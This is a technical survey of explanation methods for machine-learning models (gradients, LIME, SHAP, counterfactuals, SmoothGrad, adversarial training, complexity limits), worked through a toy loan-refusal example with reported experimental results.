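# Trade-offs between interpretability, robustness and manipulation resistance in explanation methods

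## What explanation methods produce and what is asked of them

Explanation methods describe the behaviour of a machine-learning model in a form a person can read, such as a heat map, a short list of reasons, a rule, a suggested change or a paragraph of text. Banks, employers and hospitals use models that learn from past cases to score new ones, and many of these models contain too many numbers for anyone to follow. The field that tries to make them readable is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. Most explanation methods are instead "post hoc", which means they leave the model unchanged and describe its output afterwards, usually one decision at a time.

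People want these explanations to be easy to understand, stable when nothing important has changed, hard to manipulate, and true to the model. Much of the difficulty comes from the last requirement, because an explanation short enough to read nearly always leaves out part of what the model computes.

The stock example is a refused loan. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the applicant a name, Mr Smith, and word his refusal in two ways: his low income was relevant to it, or he would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income. With a little invention the case stretches to five. Suppose the bank gives 0.1 points for every thousand euros of yearly income and 0.2 points for every year in the current job, takes off one point for each missed payment, and lends at 3.4 points. Mr Smith earns 30,000 euros,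 has two years in his job and has missed one payment. He scores 3.0 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.4, and the bank turns him down. (No bank needs an explanation method for a model this small, but a reader can check every answer below by hand.)

### Five answers to one refusal

The bank could send Mr Smith a list of scores: income −1.2, time in job −0.8, missed payments −0.5. This is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores form a heat map called a saliency map.

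Or it could send a rule: refuse anyone with an income below 35,000 euros, at least one missed payment and under four years in the job. A rule list can imitate a whole model, which makes it a surrogate (a simple stand-in for a complex model), or it can cover only the area around one case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a method called Anchors, which searches for conditions under which the model's output stays the same with high probability. Mr Smith's rule is exact. Without the job condition, it would be easier to read but wrong about an applicant with an income of 34,000 euros and ten years in the job, who scores 4.4 and gets the loan.

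A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "With 10,000 euros more income you would have been accepted." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Mr Smith would also reach 3.4 points with a clean payment record, or with five more years in his job, so the bank can choose among three true explanations.

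A fourth reply requires a bigger model than the toy one. A neural network passes its input through layers of intermediate numbers, and researchers can sometimes match part of a layer to an idea people recognise. The bank might then report a high internal value for "insecure employment". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the concept bottleneck model, which builds in this match by first converting the features into named concepts and then predicting from the concepts alone.

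The last explanation is a written paragraph, which a clerk or a language model might produce: "Your income is modest for the sum you requested, and you have changed jobs recently." It is the easiest of the five to read and the least closely tied to the arithmetic. The toy model does not use the sum requested, but Mr Smith could not tell that from the explanation.

### How the basic attributions work

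The input gradient is the simplest attribution. It measures how fast the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For Mr Smith it is 0.1 per thousand euros, 0.2 per year in the job and −1 per missed payment, and it is the same for every other applicant because the formula is a weighted sum. In a neural network the gradient varies from input to input, and one backward pass computes it for all features. It can also be misleading. Sarpong and Commey take the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to about 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The function has nearly levelled off by x = 1, so the gradient there is only about 0.034, and the one feature responsible for the whole output looks almost irrelevant.

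LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and fits a small surrogate model around a single case. It generates many altered copies of the input by switching off pieces of it (words in a text, patches in an image), runs the original model on each copy, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the input. It then chooses at most K features and fits a linear formula to the results, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. LIME trades accuracy against brevity by picking the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g in imitating the model f near the input x, πₓ is the closeness weighting and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

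Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the average prediction, when nothing about the applicant is known. Reveal his features one at a time in random order, note how much the prediction moves at each step, and average each feature's moves over all possible orders. With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

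where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP and proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. The proof leaves open what "unknown" means. In practice the method usually fills the gaps with other people's values, and since exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations, it samples.

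For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula reduces to the weight times the distance from the average. Say the average applicant earns 42,000 euros, has six years in the job and half a missed payment, and so scores 4.9. Mr Smith's income then contributes 0.1 × (30 − 42) = −1.2, and the other two contributions are calculated the same way. The three sum to −2.5, the difference between his score of 2.4 and the average applicant's 4.9. The gradient ranked missed payments first, whereas the Shapley values rank income first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to his file, while Shapley values compare him with the average applicant.

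### Four demands and their simplest measures

Researchers use the terms for these demands loosely. Subhash and colleagues found that what some call robustness, others call stability or even fidelity.

Legibility is how easily the intended reader can understand an explanation. Much of the literature calls it interpretability. The crudest proxy is sparsity: count the features with non-zero scores. Mr Smith's attribution has three. A count treats a tiny score like a huge one, however, and some researchers prefer the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, which *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies to the absolute values of the scores. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives the formula. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p_d, and compute

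G = 1 − 2 Σₖ pₖ (d − k + 0.5) / d.

The index is 0 when all scores are equal and rises towards 1 as they become more concentrated. For Mr Smith's list it is 0.19. If income had received all the attribution, it would be 0.67, the maximum for three features. The maximum for d features is 1 − 1/d, so the index for a three-line credit file is not comparable with the index for an image of 50,000 pixels.

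These numbers measure properties of the explanation, not of its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues expected machine-learning practitioners to cope with small probabilistic networks and laypeople to prefer a few weighted features, but only testing both groups can settle whether they do. Subhash and colleagues accept that every property that depends on the user has to be tested on users. Yet according to Sarpong and Commey, most evaluations of attributions have involved no people. Tests on people also have to separate understanding from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems whether or not it is true, because a true explanation of a bad model should seem implausible.

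Stability, or robustness in most papers, is how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the random seed changes slightly. The simplest measure takes a small neighbourhood around the input and records the largest change in the explanation anywhere inside it: the maximum of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ within distance r of x, where E is the explanation. Let Mr Smith's income vary by a thousand euros either way and its Shapley score moves by at most 0.1, while the gradient does not move. (Whether the worst case or the average is the right thing to record is in dispute.)

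Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes or how it behaves. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) measures it for attributions as the squared distance between the scores and the model's gradient, summed over inputs. This measure favours the gradient, which has zero error by construction, while Mr Smith's Shapley values have an error of 2.94 even though they account for his score exactly. For surrogates the usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output. If a short rule list and the bank's model agree on 95 of 100 past applicants, fidelity is 95%, but they may agree for different reasons.

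Manipulation resistance is how hard it is for someone with a motive to make an explanation misleading or to exploit what it reveals. It has no simple measure because the difficulty depends on who is trying and what they can change.

### Four parties with something to gain

An outsider may be able to alter only the input. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) collects attacks in which a small alteration drastically changes the explanation without changing the model's output. On a medical scan, such an alteration could move the heat map away from a tumour. Alterations are harder to hide in a credit file, because a changed income is easier to notice than a few changed pixels.

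The model's owner has much more power, since the owner can retrain the model until its explanations look harmless.

Whoever provides an explanation can change it without changing the model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes this provider from the model's owner, which may be a different firm. The provider can switch to another technique, change its settings, or rerun a randomised method until it gives a convenient answer. For example, comparing one applicant, Mr Smith, only with applicants who have the same income changes the Shapley value of his income from −1.2 to zero. The paper also tests three counterfactual algorithms on a real dataset of Australian credit applications. For one refused applicant, they gave different explanations, all technically correct: one changed only the entry for other investments, another only the bank-account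 entry, and the third all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex.

Wachter and colleagues wanted applicants to be able to alter future decisions. An applicant who knows the income threshold can do that by earning more or by inflating a payslip.

None of this matters much to an engineer debugging her own model, because she has no reason to mislead herself. Bordt and colleagues call such settings cooperative. They call loan refusals adversarial, because the bank knows that Mr Smith may use its explanation to contest the decision.

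Stability does not protect against all four parties. Suppose the bank refuses people by postcode. Before the auditor arrives, it adds a switch to the model that sends files that look like real applicants to the postcode rule and files that look artificial to a harmless points formula. LIME and the common versions of SHAP mix feature values, and many of the mixtures are files no real person would have, such as a student's income with thirty years in one job. These mixtures fall outside the data manifold, the small region of possible files that realistic ones occupy. The explanation therefore describes mainly the harmless formula. Slack and colleagues built classifiers on this principle in 2020, as Goethals and colleagues recount. Now add random noise to Mr Smith's income, explain the refusal again, and repeat a thousand times. Income can head the list every time. The explanation is then stable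 but false, and the test misses the fraud because it changes only the file, not the model.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that pursuing stability can make an explanation less intuitive. Tadesse and colleagues point out that, unless the model is linear, no attribution can be as faithful, stable, smooth and simple as possible all at once. The conflict arises only when explanations must be faithful, since a bank could otherwise give every applicant the reason "income", which is perfectly stable and simple. For example, a model might refuse low earners over missed payments and higher earners over short service. An applicant near the border between the two groups has one clear reason for his refusal, but a small pay rise would replace it with the other. Averaging the explanations of similar applicants gives a steadier answer, but it blends both reasons and fits nobody exactly. With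 images, the effect may be the opposite. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats smoothness as what makes a saliency map simple enough to understand, and identifies reduced faithfulness as the drawback.

The second claim is that a highly legible explanation may be easier to game. "10,000 euros more" is the most useful explanation Mr Smith could receive, but it would be equally useful to a forger. A short answer also gives a dishonest provider more true statements to choose from. But if a rule is short enough for an auditor to check against past decisions, the bank has less room to lie. Legibility could therefore make cheating easier for one party and harder for another.

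## Smoothing saliency maps: what stability gains and what it hides

Saliency maps are a good place to test whether stability makes an explanation less intuitive, because the raw ones are both unstable and hard to read. A plain gradient map of a photograph tends to look like static, slightly denser around the object. To find out where the static comes from, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added a little random noise to an image and tracked the gradient of a single pixel along the line between the two versions. A person could not tell the two versions apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the gradient still varied widely, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

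Such swings are likely because many image classifiers pass their intermediate numbers through ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries.

### How curvature limits the change

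How far a gradient can move depends on the model's curvature, which is the rate at which its slope changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the link for a very small network, f(x) = H(w·x), which multiplies the features by weights w, adds up the results and applies a smooth function H. The gradient of this network is H′(w·x) w. Take a nearby input x′, and write s for w·x and s′ for w·x′. The explanation then changes by

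‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ = |H′(s′) − H′(s)| ‖w‖.

By the mean value theorem, H′(s′) − H′(s) equals H″(ξ)(s′ − s) for some ξ between s and s′. The difference s′ − s is w·(x′ − x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size to ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖. Putting the steps together gives

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Low curvature and small weights therefore guarantee a stable map. A map can also be stable when curvature is high, because the formula gives only an upper limit, which is often loose. Suppose Mr Smith's bank turns his points into a probability of repayment with the S-shaped logistic function, centred on the threshold of 3.4. Its largest curvature is about 0.096, and ‖w‖² is 0.1² + 0.2² + 1² = 1.05, so an extra thousand euros of income can change his gradient by at most 0.10. The actual change is 0.009. The bound is much larger because it allows for a change in the most sensitive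 direction, while income has a small weight.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound for networks with many layers. Their bound grows with the weights of every layer and with the curvature of the activation function, which is usually ReLU. An attacker can exploit high curvature to change a saliency map without changing the prediction, but the instability is a problem even without an attack. Researchers have tried to reduce it by averaging the gradient, smoothing the activation function and training the network on altered images.

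### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise to several copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps, without changing the network. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. They had no true map to compare with, so they judged the maps by eye, and in a random sample of 200 images they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient. They conceded that the speckle in plain gradient maps might be faithful if the network relies on scattered pixels.

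SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an image, rather than averaging neighbouring pixels in the saliency map. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that this average is the exact gradient of a different model, which is obtained by blurring the original's output with Gaussian noise and is not itself used to make decisions.

A smoothed gradient can differ greatly from the original gradient, even for a function of one variable. For example, f(x) = x + sin(3x) is a rising line with ripples. Its gradient, 1 + 3cos(3x), ranges from −2 to 4 and is negative for 39% of inputs. At those inputs, a small increase in x lowers the output, although the general trend is upward. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise of standard deviation s leaves the 1 unchanged but multiplies the cosine term by exp(−9s²/2), shrinking it because the noise mixes crests with troughs.

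| Noise width s | Amplitude of the cosine term | Range of the smoothed gradient | Mean squared error against the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 to 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 to 1.97 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 4.40 |

At s = 1 the explanation is almost perfectly stable, but it shows x raising the output by nearly the same amount everywhere and hides every local reversal. The reversals are already gone at s = 0.5, where the smoothed gradient never drops below zero. The gradient still varies considerably there, so a reader might well assume that the detail was intact.

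The accuracy of the smoothed gradient depends on the size of change the reader has in mind. The raw gradient is right for a tiny step. But if x rises from 0 by 2.09, the length of one ripple, the output also rises by 2.09. The raw gradient at 0 is 4 and predicts a rise of 8.4, while the gradient smoothed at s = 1 predicts 2.2.

Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, build this dependence into a measure called infidelity. They choose a distribution of changes to the input, use the explanation to predict how much each change will alter the output, and average the squared errors. As the changes shrink towards zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity becomes the plain gradient, but for larger changes another explanation can do better. They also measure sensitivity, the worst-case change in the explanation near the input. An explanation that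 gives the same scores for every input has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible, even if the scores are meaningless.

Moderate smoothing with SmoothGrad made gradient maps of handwritten digits both more stable and more faithful, cutting sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Past a certain radius, then, more smoothing made the maps more stable but less faithful. This result depends on the choice of measure. Tadesse and colleagues judge a map by its closeness to the raw gradient, and by that standard any smoothing that alters the map is a loss.

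Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps stay the same when a network is retrained on different pictures. They trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and compared their maps of the same test images. They took the 500 brightest pixels of each map and divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 6% for plain gradients and 12% after smoothing, so even with smoothing, most of the brightest pixels depended on which photographs were in the training set. Ye and Farnia also prove that their upper limit on this instability falls as the noise used for smoothing widens, while the limit on the distance from the raw map grows in proportion to the noise. The measured instability and distance moved in the same directions.

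The noise brings a defect of its own. Add it to a nearly black pixel and the result may be darker than black, which no image contains. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), such out-of-range values put new noise into almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%. (Random noise can also support formal guarantees about how far a map can change, at a further cost.)

### Changing the model instead

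Averaging makes an explanation less faithful because it explains a smoothed model that nobody uses. Using the smoothed model itself would remove this problem. For example, if x + sin(3x) were replaced with its blurred version at s = 1, which is roughly x + 0.01 sin(3x), the plain gradient of the replacement would be identical to the stable explanation in the last row of the table. That explanation would then have no error, and it would hide no reversals because the new function has none.

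Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model, so a robust model already has stable explanations. Combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel makes its explanations strictly more stable but may also make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had reached a similar conclusion using a different approximation, and describes some SmoothGrad maps as visually plausible but irrelevant to the model's score. Neither result conflicts with the gains that Yeh and colleagues measured, since Tan and Tian prove that greater stability can reduce faithfulness, not that every gain in stability does.

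"For free" refers only to the explanation. Someone still has to produce the robust model, and that may cost accuracy or computing time.

One way to smooth a saliency map is to round off the corner in ReLU. The usual replacement is Softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), whose curvature is never more than β/4. A small β gives a gentle bend, and as β grows the function approaches ReLU. For f(x) = H(w·x), halving β halves the bound on how much the gradient can change, as long as the weights stay the same.

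*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposed making the swap only when computing the map, so the original network still makes the predictions. The maps were about as resistant to manipulation as SmoothGrad's and needed one pass through the network instead of 10 to 50. For a network with one layer, the paper proves that the two methods are mathematically related. The swap therefore has the same weakness as SmoothGrad, because the map explains a different network from the one that makes the predictions.

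Smoothing a trained network's activations can stabilize its saliency maps but destroy its accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) measures how far a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can turn the direction of the map, on a scale where 0 means no change and 2 is roughly the maximum. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, smoothing the activations of a trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduced this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.00. It also reduced accuracy from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing, so the stable map explained a network that could no longer classify the images. Gentler smoothing would presumably reduce accuracy less, but a reader who saw only the map could not tell which kind had been used.

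The damage nearly vanished when the networks used smooth activations from the start of training. Sensitivity was then 0.10, with an accuracy of 75%. Two other methods reached higher accuracy with similar sensitivity. A direct penalty on how steeply the output responds to the input gave a sensitivity of 0.11 and an accuracy of 84%, though training took about four times as long. Training with a large learning rate, which means taking bigger steps at each update, gave 0.10 and 83% with no extra computation. Large steps tend to carry the training away from sharply curved solutions. In these experiments, stability and accuracy improved together. The networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset, and whether the result holds for large pretrained models is an open question.

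### Measuring the gap

Smoothly trained networks also produce visually simpler maps. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* measures this with a metric it calls expected frequency, which splits a map into coarse and fine spatial patterns and averages their frequencies, weighted by each pattern's strength. Finer patterns have higher frequencies, so grainy maps score higher than smooth ones.

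The paper also defines an explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the real model and the smoother stand-in behind the map, summed over the data. Since the stand-in is usually implicit, the gap is hard to compute directly, so the paper uses the change in expected frequency instead.

For a ReLU network trained on ImageNette, the plain gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The plain gradient map of a network trained with rounded activations had an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and had no gap. SmoothGrad lowered that network's figure only slightly, to 0.196. On the full ImageNet, Grad-CAM, which produces maps with soft blobs, had the largest gap. It roughly halved the expected frequency of a ResNet-50's maps, from 0.263 to 0.133.

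These figures support Tan and Tian's division between free and costly stability, but only weakly. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition for any network. The substitute measure also captures only how grainy a map is, so two maps that highlight opposite corners of an image can have a gap of zero. Guided backpropagation, for example, alters the explanation by discarding negative gradients on their way back through the network, yet its gap on the smoothly trained network was 0.000.

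### Training against the worst nearby image

Adversarial training was invented to protect predictions, and its effect on explanations is a by-product. For each training image, the procedure searches for a small alteration that increases the network's error as much as possible. It takes small steps in the direction of greater error and cuts the alteration back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit ε. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

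Yeh and colleagues give a reason to expect steadier gradients from this. For a two-class problem they prove that the average error on altered images is at most

ordinary error + ε × (average size of the gradient) + (ε²/2) × (average worst curvature nearby).

A network with small gradients and low curvature therefore resists alterations well. The theorem does not establish the converse, because a procedure can reduce an error without reducing its upper bound. The accompanying experiment on handwritten digits still supported the curvature argument. Adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of gradient maps from 2.32 to 0.21 and their infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36.

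*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* had linked adversarial training to sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues examined its effects together, comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. This block, placed near the start of the network, applies a Gaussian blur to each grid of intermediate numbers, combines the blurred grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the original grids. It is meant to suppress the fine fluctuations that remain after adversarial training.

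The experiments used three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNette. The explanation measures are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. A higher Gini index means a sparser map. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's raw class scores, over nearby images with the same predicted class, and lower is better. Faithfulness is the drop in performance after removing the pixels that the map ranked highest, and a larger drop is better.

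| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
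| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only slightly sparser on ImageNette. It also made them more stable when random noise was added to the input image, and the Gaussian smoothing block improved this input-side stability further, most of all on ImageNette. But adversarial training reduced output-side stability on all three datasets, and the Gaussian block recovered only part of the loss, hardly any of it on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave better results than ordinary training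 on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the median filter made things worse for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Bhusal and colleagues present the loss of output stability as a real drawback of adversarial training, but some of it may come from the formula used to measure it. The formula divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's own score. Many scores in a sparse map are near zero, so tiny changes there can produce a large number. The formula then divides by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to keep small. Both effects would raise the measured instability of a robust network's sparse map even if a person saw the map change less, as the comparison under random noise suggests.

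Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on the two sets of small images and by 25 to 30 on ImageNette. Mehrpanah and colleagues found no such drop on ImageNette, where their ResNet-50 reached 78% with adversarial training and 77% without it. The sensitivity of its maps fell from 0.61 to 0.21. The two groups used different networks and training settings and started from very different baselines, so the effect of adversarial training on accuracy seems to depend heavily on how it is done.

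### What 65 students preferred

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps from all three training regimes to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 pairs of image and map, drawn from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in random order and without knowing which network each map came from. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and the second was that the student trusted the classification based on the explanation.

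Mean ratings for sufficiency were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. For trust they were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% picked the smoothed version as the most comprehensible, 27% the one from adversarial training alone and 15% the ordinary one. They often called the ordinary maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better.

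The students judged the maps that were steadiest under noise the easiest to understand, so the claim that stable explanations are less intuitive looks wrong as a general rule, at least for saliency maps. The main drawbacks are lower faithfulness when one smooths the explanation and, sometimes, lower accuracy when one smooths the model. The students' preference was weak, however. A score of 3.33 is barely above neutral, and adding the block to adversarial training raised trust by only 0.06 points.

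The ratings also cannot show that anyone understood a network better. The students did not have to predict what a network would do with a new image or spot a mistake, so a map could score well just by looking plausible, with the expected object lit up. The trust ratings are even harder to interpret. The students trusted the ordinarily trained networks least, although these were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the other two kinds. The students were also comparing three kinds of network rather than three explanations of one network, so the untidy maps may have accurately shown that the network itself was untidy.

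Yeh and colleagues ran a much smaller study in which the question had a right answer. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a written caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the image and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and had to say which half the network had used. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad, and 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity. That last method had an advantage because it worked by removing the left or right half of the picture, and participants had to choose between the same two halves. There were only 32 answers per method, so small differences are not meaningful, but the SmoothGrad result is a reason not to assume that a cleaner-looking map is more informative.

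### Detail that readers may need

Smoothing did no harm in that test, because the raw maps were useless for the purpose too. There is little evidence that stabilised maps have deprived readers of information they needed. The closest evidence in the students' comments concerns maps from adversarial training without the smoothing block. Several students called those maps sharper but incomplete, saying they "miss structure around the object". A sparse map can be stable because it leaves out the parts that would have changed. If the network uses a coat's outline to tell it from a dress, a map that shows only the collar omits part of the reason for the classification. But the network may ignore the outline, in which case the map the students wanted would be wrong.

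Ye and Farnia argue that the need for detail depends on the task. Researchers have used saliency maps to find the region of a retinal photograph that relates to anaemia. For that purpose, a pattern that disappears after retraining is useless, and smoothing helps to filter it out. But an engineer who wants to know why a particular network misread a particular scan is looking for patterns specific to that network. In the rippled function, the engineer's bug could be one of the reversals, and smoothing with s = 0.5 would already have removed it.

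The argument is convincing, but Ye and Farnia tested it on networks, not on engineers. A direct test would plant a fault in one network, give some readers its raw maps and others its smoothed maps, and count how many in each group found the fault. Bhusal and colleagues' ratings are no substitute for that count. The caption experiment comes closest, but only because its participants could give wrong answers.

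## Naming only a few reasons: what brevity costs in accuracy and stability

A refusal letter that names two factors can leave out part of the reason, as can a sparse saliency map. The letter has to be short because few applicants would read a list of forty weighted features. But a short explanation can be wrong about some cases, and the reasons it names can depend on arbitrary details of the calculation. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, although the proofs cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

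### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

A proof about brevity needs a measure of length that does not depend on wording, usually Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f's output for every input. By the same measure, a string that repeats 01 a million times is simple because a one-line loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, since a program can include a translator from one language to another. No procedure can calculate K for every function, so K is useful in proofs but impractical for scoring actual explanations.

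Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the model f, and proves a "complexity gap theorem". If K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

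The proof is this short because the theorem nearly restates the definition. The theorem guarantees at least one disagreement but doesn't show where it occurs. For example, dropping the job condition from Mr Smith's three-part rule makes it wrong about some low earners with long service. But if low earners with a missed payment have always changed jobs recently, the bank will never meet such people, and the shorter rule will be right about every applicant.

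The same can happen with a whole model. Suppose the bank's software contains thousands of odd exceptions for negative incomes. They make the model far more complex, yet a one-line points formula that ignores them matches it on every real file. The formula's average error is therefore zero over files that occur, although Rao also states that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero. Disagreement on impossible files doesn't harm applicants, but it can harm auditors, because people who build models to mislead LIME and SHAP exploit those files.

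Explaining one decision is easier than explaining a model. Rao points out that any stand-in that is accurate everywhere is at least as accurate near Mr Smith. The best local explanation of a given length is therefore never worse than the best global one, and it is often much better. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the single number f(x) is correct to within Lr for every input within distance r of x. For example, Mr Smith's score of 2.4 is correct to within 0.1 for anyone whose file differs from his only in income, and by at most a thousand euros.

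Rao covers all inputs by cutting the input space into small boxes and giving one value for each. With features scaled from 0 to 1, L equal to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, three features need 5,832 boxes and ten need about 10¹⁵. These counts are upper limits on the length, and a description can be shorter. The bank's formula, for example, describes its model exactly with three weights and a threshold.

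### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Chatbots and image generators have no such formula, and their outputs are partly random. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold for a system of this kind: the task is complex, the system performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Complete faithfulness requires that a program reading the explanation be able to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Because understanding is hard to define mathematically, Suzuki and Wang require the explanation to be short instead, reasoning that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read.

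Apart from some small terms, their inequality is

average of −log₂ Q(y|x) + average length of eₓ ≥ average of C(y|x).

Here x is an input such as a prompt, y is a correct output, and Q(y|x) is the probability that the system assigns to y. The first term is therefore small when the system performs well. The explanation eₓ describes the system's behaviour on x, and its length is measured in bits. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.

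The inequality follows from a compression argument. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q, and a standard code based on Q encodes y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the code is short, the explanation has to be long.

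If correct answers need 10,000 bits on average and the first term of Suzuki and Wang's inequality is 2,000, a faithful explanation takes roughly 8,000 bits per prompt. That is a little over 1,100 characters at seven bits each, which anyone could read in a minute or two. The impossibility therefore requires a task far more complex than this one, and Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically compute the complexity of a real task. Their inequality places almost no constraint on an explanation of Mr Smith's refusal, because the output is one word and a program that prints "refuse" is short whatever his file contains.

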